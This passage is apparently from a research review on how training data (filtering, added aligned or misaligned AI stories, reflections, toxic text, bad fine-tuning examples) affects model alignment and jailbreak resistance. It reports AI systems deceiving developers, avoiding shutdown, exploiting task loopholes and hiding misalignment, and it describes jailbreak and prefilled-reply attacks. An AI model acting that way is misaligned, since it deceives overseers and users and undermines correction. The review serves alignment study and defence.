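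Research on models' internal activity also supports this. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after this kind of training. They found that a pattern of activity they call a toxic persona feature most strongly controlled the bad behaviour. Marks and colleagues add that the same feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Wang and colleagues also found that training on a few hundred benign examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

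Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, followed four traits, including evil and sycophancy, through the training of the model OLMo-3-7B. For each trait, they took the average difference in the model's internal activity between text that expressed the trait and text that expressed its opposite. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it wrote strengthened the trait. Differences that had this effect appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and the early ones still worked on the finished assistant. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) similarly found that base models encode emotion as well as instruction-tuned models do.

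This is strong evidence that post-training preserves much of what a model uses to portray harmful characters, but weaker evidence that the assistant's everyday behaviour consists of portraying one.

In the online discussion of *the persona selection model*, a reader objected that the opposite results would have supported it equally well. The reader argued that most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so if the models had stayed benign, people could have said that the training had selected a careless persona. A co-author replied that the code in the experiment looked egregious or malicious, but the reader disputed that description.

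They disagree about how much more likely a malicious programmer is than a careless one to write each example. Suppose there are 1,000 careless programmers for every malicious one. If the malicious one is twice as likely to write each example, ten examples by the same person bring the odds to about even, and a large training set makes malice almost certain. If careless programmers are just as likely to write such code, no number of examples changes the odds. The account gives a firm prediction only if someone measures that ratio beforehand. The reader accepted that it was harder to explain away another result, in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century.

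### Is the Assistant all there is?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains. They compare several possibilities:

| Account | Where the assistant's goals come from | Is it enough to understand the Assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | The Assistant, which a neutral model simulates | Yes |
| Router | Personas, and a simple mechanism that switches between them | No |
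| Actor | Another human-like persona that plays the Assistant | Only if it plays the part faithfully |
| Narrative | The story in which the Assistant is a character | No |
| Shoggoth (an alien creature behind a mask) | The model itself, which plays the Assistant for its own ends | No |

They illustrate the router with two personas. Alice knows about events up to 2025, and Bob only about events up to 2020. Developers train the model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives users even though neither persona is dishonest, so checking each persona's honesty would not reveal the deception.

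Some evidence counts against the extreme accounts. In one test, a user's message promises Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it tends to prefer if a coin lands heads, and a harmful task if it lands tails. When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. A pure predictor of human text would not be expected to favour the Assistant's preferred task. There is also evidence against a hidden agent pursuing goals of its own, since post-trained models usually produce text much like a base model's, with no sign of such an agent, when the input isn't formatted as a conversation. Marks and colleagues think this evidence does little to decide between the accounts.

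A corpus may determine less about the finished system as post-training grows. Another reader argued that large amounts of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, would gradually distort the Assistant. Marks and colleagues report that their account did not seem to predict behaviour any less well during 2025, when post-training expanded substantially, though this is an impression rather than a measurement.

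### Rules that fit the same corpus

Even if the persona account were completely right, the corpus would not determine which rule the Assistant follows. The pretraining loss is a sum over contexts:

Σ P(c) × average of −log p(u | c)

P(c) is how often context c occurs in the corpus. In a common context, the loss is lowest when the model matches the corpus, so enough text determines what a well-trained model does there. If a context never occurs, P(c) is zero and the model's behaviour in that context doesn't affect the loss.

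Suppose every AI assistant in a corpus tells the truth, and the user could have checked the answer in every conversation. The rules "tell the truth" and "tell the truth when someone could check" then predict the same text and have the same loss. They differ only when nobody can check, for instance when an AI system reports on work too technical for its users to review. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the two rules, just as it would not show whether the careful drivers were slowing for pedestrians or for darkness.

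Post-training has the same gap, because developers can reward or correct only the answers they see. The lying Alice and the ignorant Bob give the same denial about the Olympics, so training on that denial does not distinguish between them.

Something other than the loss must therefore determine which of the equally well-fitting rules a model learns. Marks and colleagues think that neural networks tend to reuse what they have already learned. If so, simulating a familiar kind of character would be the easiest way to fit the post-training data. The persona selection model is partly a conjecture about how training selects among these rules. It narrows the possibilities, since a stable human-like character is more predictable than an arbitrary rule, but it leaves open which character the model learns, because a corpus of human writing contains both honest people and people who are honest only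 when someone might check.

The corpus also cannot determine which character should be the assistant. As with the clusters of drivers, someone has to make that judgement from outside the data. Minder and colleagues worry that standard post-training provides too little of this judgement, and that the assistant ends up as a patchwork of whatever voices the corpus contained. To find out which rule about honesty such an assistant had learned, its developers would need to ask it questions whose answers they knew but which it had every reason to think nobody could check.

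## What happens when harmful text is removed, marked or outweighed in pretraining?

Developers can test whether harmful text makes a model behave badly by changing the corpus and training a new model on it. Reading the corpus cannot answer this, because something else about the training may be the cause. If two models differ only in their training text and one behaves worse, the text caused the difference, apart from random variation between training runs.

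The experiment measures the effect of the whole change, and removing text without changing something else is hard. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, filled the gap by repeating documents they had kept. Minder and colleagues left harmful documents in place but did not train the filtered model to predict them. Random variation is also hard to rule out. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, which was too much for them to repeat.

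### Text about AI systems

Tice and colleagues tested whether assistants behave worse because their corpora describe AI systems behaving badly. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. They left the first corpus unaltered and used a keyword filter to remove most discussion of AI from the second, which cut about 9% of documents. The other two corpora included millions of invented articles, lectures and stories in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. The AI systems took misaligned actions in one corpus, such as deceiving their developers or avoiding shutdown, and aligned actions in the other. The added documents made up about 1% of the training text.

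The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned action to choose from. In one question, an AI system is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers held out the rest. The base models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Training text | Questions the documents covered | Held-out questions |
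|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The aligned examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the held-out questions. The misaligned examples made no difference on those questions. This is good evidence that describing well-behaved AI systems helps, but weaker evidence that describing badly behaved ones does harm. The filtered model doesn't settle whether such descriptions do harm, because the filter removed neutral discussion of AI as well as negative stories. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites some support for the claim that they do, reporting that Chen and others made models exploit loopholes in their tasks more often by training them on documents that said language models do this.

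The two-option format also makes the higher rates hard to interpret. The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always guessed would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time. A model that guessed on 90% of the questions and chose the aligned action on the rest would score 45%. The rise from 45% to 51% could therefore mean that the model became more prone to misbehave, or only that it guessed more.

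Guessing would not produce a rate of 9%, but training on situations similar to the test questions might. Tice and colleagues also tried adding fiction with admirable AI characters, which was much less effective than adding documents about the kinds of situation tested. They acknowledge that the documents' similarity to the test questions may be the main reason for the difference. Even the held-out questions had the same format and concerned similar dilemmas. Choosing the better of two described actions is also easier than behaving well during a long task, which these models were not capable enough to attempt.

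All four models then went through the same post-training, on about two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on aligned examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained on misaligned examples had done worse than the unfiltered one before post-training, but now did better. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier for post-training to target. However, their post-training data dealt mainly with harmful requests from users. Examples about deception and seeking power might have narrowed the gap between the models.

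Aligned examples also worked when they were added only at the end of base training, with about a tenth as much invented text. The rate after post-training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the examples were spread throughout base training.

### Keeping harmful documents and commenting on them

Minder and colleagues kept the harmful documents and inserted short reflections on them. A language model wrote each reflection in the first person, following a written statement of values called a constitution. A marker before the reflection identified the assistant as the speaker. The pretrained model therefore learned both to predict the harmful document and to respond to it as the desired assistant would.

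The researchers added reflections to every document that their classifier scored 3 or more for harm and to an equal amount of harmless text. About 10% of all documents received reflections, but the reflections made up only 0.55% of the training text. The researchers compared 3-billion-parameter models trained with reflections throughout pretraining, only in its final stage, or not at all. One of the models without reflections was trained on a filtered corpus.

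Reflections throughout pretraining reduced risky choices by about 18 percentage points compared with ordinary training, on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. Neither filtering nor late reflections produced this improvement. With a smaller model and a fifth of the text, the reduction was only about 2 points, so a small experiment could have missed the effect.

The results were different for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do something it would normally refuse. Every model trained with reflections resisted jailbreaks better than the ordinary and filtered models, even when the reflections were added only late in training.

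The two groups tested different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether late changes work. Tice and colleagues added documents about the kinds of choice that appeared in their test. Minder and colleagues added comments on ordinary web documents, then tested the model on unfamiliar dilemmas. Late training may be enough to teach a model how an AI system should act in a familiar kind of situation, while broader values take longer to learn. This explanation is a guess, because the experiments also used different models and post-training.

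The effect of the reflections depended on post-training. Minder and colleagues prepared two sets of replies to the same user requests, one with the style and values of the reflections and one with the original replies. Early reflections reduced risky choices only when post-training used the matching replies. The measured effect of a change to pretraining text can therefore be large or almost zero, depending on the post-training that follows.

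Some of what the model learned in pretraining did carry over directly. When the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, the model with early reflections still cited that article 21% as often as it did after full post-training. The ordinary model never cited it.

Further training on chemistry weakened the models' resistance to jailbreaks. The success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in one safety example from the original post-training for every 20 chemistry examples brought the rate back to about 2% for every model. The models with early reflections kept their advantage on moral dilemmas even without the safety examples.

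### Can toxic text make a model less toxic?

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately added text that developers usually remove. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a clean web corpus plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, training each version twice.

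They expected more toxic text to give the model a clearer internal representation of toxicity. A model represents many concepts as directions in its internal activity, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. For a concept with direction vᵢ, of length 1, they define entanglement as

largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

If the largest overlap between toxicity's direction and any other concept's direction is 0.8, moving the model's internal activity 10 units away from toxicity also moves it 8 units along that other direction, which can damage unrelated abilities. In a tiny artificial network, a rare concept overlapped less with others as its share of the data grew. In the language models, simple classifiers also detected toxicity from internal activity more accurately after training with 25% toxic text.

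The researchers then steered the models away from toxicity as the models generated text. An automatic scorer rated the output from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts. The last column is the model's prediction loss on ordinary text, where lower is better.

| Toxic share and steering | ToxiGen prompts | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 0%, medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
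| 0%, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10%, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10%, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10%, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10%, strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Training on toxic text made the model more toxic without steering but less toxic with it. The fairest comparison is between versions with similar losses, because strong steering can reduce toxicity by damaging the model's writing. At a loss of about 2.85, the version trained on toxic text scored 8.2 on ToxiGen, compared with 19.8 for the clean one. On the other prompts, the two scored about the same, at 14.3 and 13.3, so the benefit depends on the test.

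Toxicity after steering was lowest when the toxic share was 10%. At higher shares it rose but stayed below the clean model's level. Training on pairs of better and worse answers showed a similar pattern, with ToxiGen scores of 38.9 at a toxic share of 0%, 26.9 at 15% and 29.3 at 20%. Toxic pretraining data made little difference when the model was fine-tuned on good answers alone, lowering the score from 39.3 to 37.5 at best. Li, Chen and colleagues advise developers to find the right proportion by experiment.

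Developers who don't intend to steer or retrain the model have no reason to add toxic text. The evidence on jailbreaks is also limited. With strong steering, automated attacks succeeded on 77 of 200 harmful requests against the 10% model and 92 against the clean one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Knowledge and conduct

Filtering worked much better in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tried to keep a model from learning about certain dangerous areas of biology, and tested its knowledge with questions on related but less hazardous facts. Their strongest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of pretraining documents. The resulting model did no better than chance when it had to judge answers without seeing the alternatives. The filter had no noticeable effect on unrelated abilities.

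The effect of filtering was also hard to undo with further training. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, and these models still resisted the training better than models with other safeguards. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps. But the filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer if it was supplied with the question. Filtering therefore gives little protection if a model can search for the removed documents.

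Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, got the opposite result when they filtered for harmful content in general. They scored documents from 0 for safe to 5 for very harmful, and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections and additions. After safety training, every model refused almost all harmful requests. The differences appeared only after a little further training on school mathematics, when harmful requests succeeded at these rates:

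| Pretraining text | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| All documents | 38.8% |
| Only documents scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten versions of documents scored 1 to 3 added | 33.6% |
| Dialogues refusing harmful requests also added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons also added | 20.0% |
| Unsafe passages also tagged, and tags used in writing | 8.4% |

Each row from the third onwards builds on the one before, so the table doesn't show how well each measure would work alone. The strict filter also removed mildly sensitive documents, including anything else a model could have learned from them. Its 5-point disadvantage is therefore a reason to doubt this filter, but not filtering in general.

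Maini and colleagues tagged unsafe passages by inserting a special marker at random points in them. When the finished model writes, a program keeps several possible continuations and discards the half that seem most likely to lead to the marker. Adding tags only after pretraining was much less effective, and about 30% of harmful requests succeeded. Maini and colleagues connect the method to 2023 work by Korbak and others, who pretrained small models on text labelled with human preference scores. Those models were less toxic than ones corrected by fine-tuning.

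Training a model on labelled text and then prompting it with the good label is similar to conditioning a sequence model on a safe run. But a toxicity label describes the text itself, which the model controls. A toxic passage therefore can't get a good label by luck, as a dangerous drive can when it happens to end without a crash.

O'Brien and colleagues explain the conflicting results by separating knowledge from propensities, meaning tendencies to behave in certain ways. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, but a model doesn't need such knowledge to insult someone or try to help with a harmful request. For example, a model can't reveal the combination of a safe if it never saw it, because nothing else in the corpus determines the number. It can still build an insult from ordinary words without having seen one, so removing insults may only deprive it of examples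 of what to avoid.

They offer this as a hypothesis, but it fits most of these results. As a check, they tested Maini and colleagues' models and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

### When safe text implies unsafe answers

Filtering can fail even for knowledge if the remaining text implies what the filter removed. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses invented facts about which drugs cause which effects. A statement that a drug causes heart failure counts as safe, because patients need to know about side effects. Answering a request for a drug that causes heart failure counts as unsafe, even though the answer contains the same fact, stated from effect to drug instead of from drug to effect.

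The researchers removed every unsafe statement, but the models still saw the dangerous effects in one direction and learned from harmless examples how to reverse a statement. After safety training, the models refused direct requests. But 30.6% of harmful requests succeeded when an attacker started the reply for them, and 43.2% did after further harmless training. Rewriting the unsafe statements as warnings instead of removing them gave higher rates, 43.0% and 62.0%.

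Rewriting can change the attitude a model learns without removing the facts. A warning that a drug causes heart failure still identifies the drug, and this test measured whether a model would reveal it. The result therefore need not contradict Maini and colleagues' finding that rewriting helps.

Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%. O'Brien and colleagues also removed a whole topic, without a comparable loss. Dangerous effects probably made up much more of the artificial world than dangerous biology does of the web.

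Li, Tang and colleagues did better by adding a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after each short stretch of pretraining text and training the model to stop after an unsafe verdict. In the artificial world, this reduced the two rates to 7.6% and 2.2% without lowering accuracy. In a larger model trained on web text, the protection depended on who controlled the model. After harmful fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 7% when the provider could mix in safety examples and prompt the model to begin with a verdict, and 79.5% without those two measures. The dangerous knowledge remained in the model, and someone with full control could remove the checking behaviour.

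### How little bad fine-tuning data is enough?

Post-training uses much less text than pretraining, and bad examples in it can have broad effects. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different proportions of bad answers. When 25% of the answers in a set of health advice were subtly wrong, the model began to show malice or recommend crimes in reply to unrelated questions. In a set of coding examples, the same effect appeared when 75% of the answers were insecure code.

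At 25%, that is only 1,500 wrong answers. Tice and colleagues added about seven million documents about misaligned AI systems, with no effect on answers to their held-out questions. The tests were too different to compare directly, but a document about another AI system is much weaker evidence of how the assistant behaves than a fine-tuning example, which is the assistant's own reply.

When only 5% of the examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although the misalignment score was still zero. A developer who tested only the model's answers would have missed this change.

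Retraining a model that had learned from insecure code on only about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. A similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. However, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that training on helpful and harmless examples can hide misalignment. It fell on the usual tests as the researchers added more good examples, but a prompt about coding still brought it out, even after the most training. A low score after retraining therefore doesn't show that the model has lost the bad behaviour.

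Removing the visibly bad examples before training may not be enough either. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) studied invented records of AI agents at work, produced by a model with harmful intentions. Training on these records made other models misaligned, and did so just as often after the researchers deleted the harmful actions. The remaining harmless actions apparently still contained enough traces of the first model's character for other models to learn it, unlike the uneventful runs of reckless drivers.

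*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that fine-tuning can make a model give unsafe answers even when every training example is acceptable in its original context. For instance, a model trained to give a hospital doctor the dose of a dangerous drug might give the same answer to anyone who asks. A filter that judges one example at a time would keep the conversation with the doctor.

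Some of these failures may be predictable. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), an AI system read a training set and estimated the probability of each kind of failure before training. Its forecasts were well above chance. Removing the examples it flagged made models more aligned on most multiple-choice comparisons, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

### Should developers filter?

The case for filtering is strongest when a model would need specific information to do serious harm. O'Brien and colleagues' results support filtering in such cases, particularly for models whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

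Young (2026), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, argues for filtering the corpus more than once. A model trained on the filtered corpus would filter it again, and a new model would train on the result. If each pass removes a fraction p of the remaining harmful documents, the share left after n passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 80%, two passes leave 4%. The formula assumes each pass catches some of what the last one missed. A filter that always misses the same kind of document removes nothing more on its second pass. Retraining might change what the filter misses, but Young has not tested this.

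The proposal's other attraction is that people can read documents, whereas they can't easily read a model's internal workings. But if reviewers find nothing harmful in a random sample of 3,000 documents, they can only conclude, as with 3,000 runs without an accident, that the harmful share is probably below about 1 in 1,000. A corpus of 500 million documents could still contain almost 500,000 harmful ones. Reviewers who read one document at a time could also miss the danger seen in the artificial drug world, where harmless statements combine to give a harmful answer. Young acknowledges this and thinks repeated filtering might make it worse by leaving only documents that look harmless individually.

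The main argument for keeping harmful text is that a model may need examples of harm to recognise it. Young doubts this, because toxic text should look unusual to a model trained on clean text. Li, Chen and colleagues have evidence against his view, at least for small models. Their models got steadily better at detecting toxicity as the toxic share of their training data rose.

*Position* (2026) also raises the political objection that the methods used to remove dangerous information can suppress any other information that someone considers unwanted. Anyone who filters or manipulates public data could also influence other developers' models without those developers knowing.

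On present evidence, the best policy is to remove specific dangerous knowledge that can't be inferred from the rest of the corpus, and to keep most examples of bad conduct with a comment or label that shows what is wrong with them. Many documents contain both, such as a forum post that boasts about a fraud and explains how to commit it. A developer could rewrite the post to keep the account of the victim's losses and leave out the method, then test whether the trained model can still infer the method from the rest of its training data.
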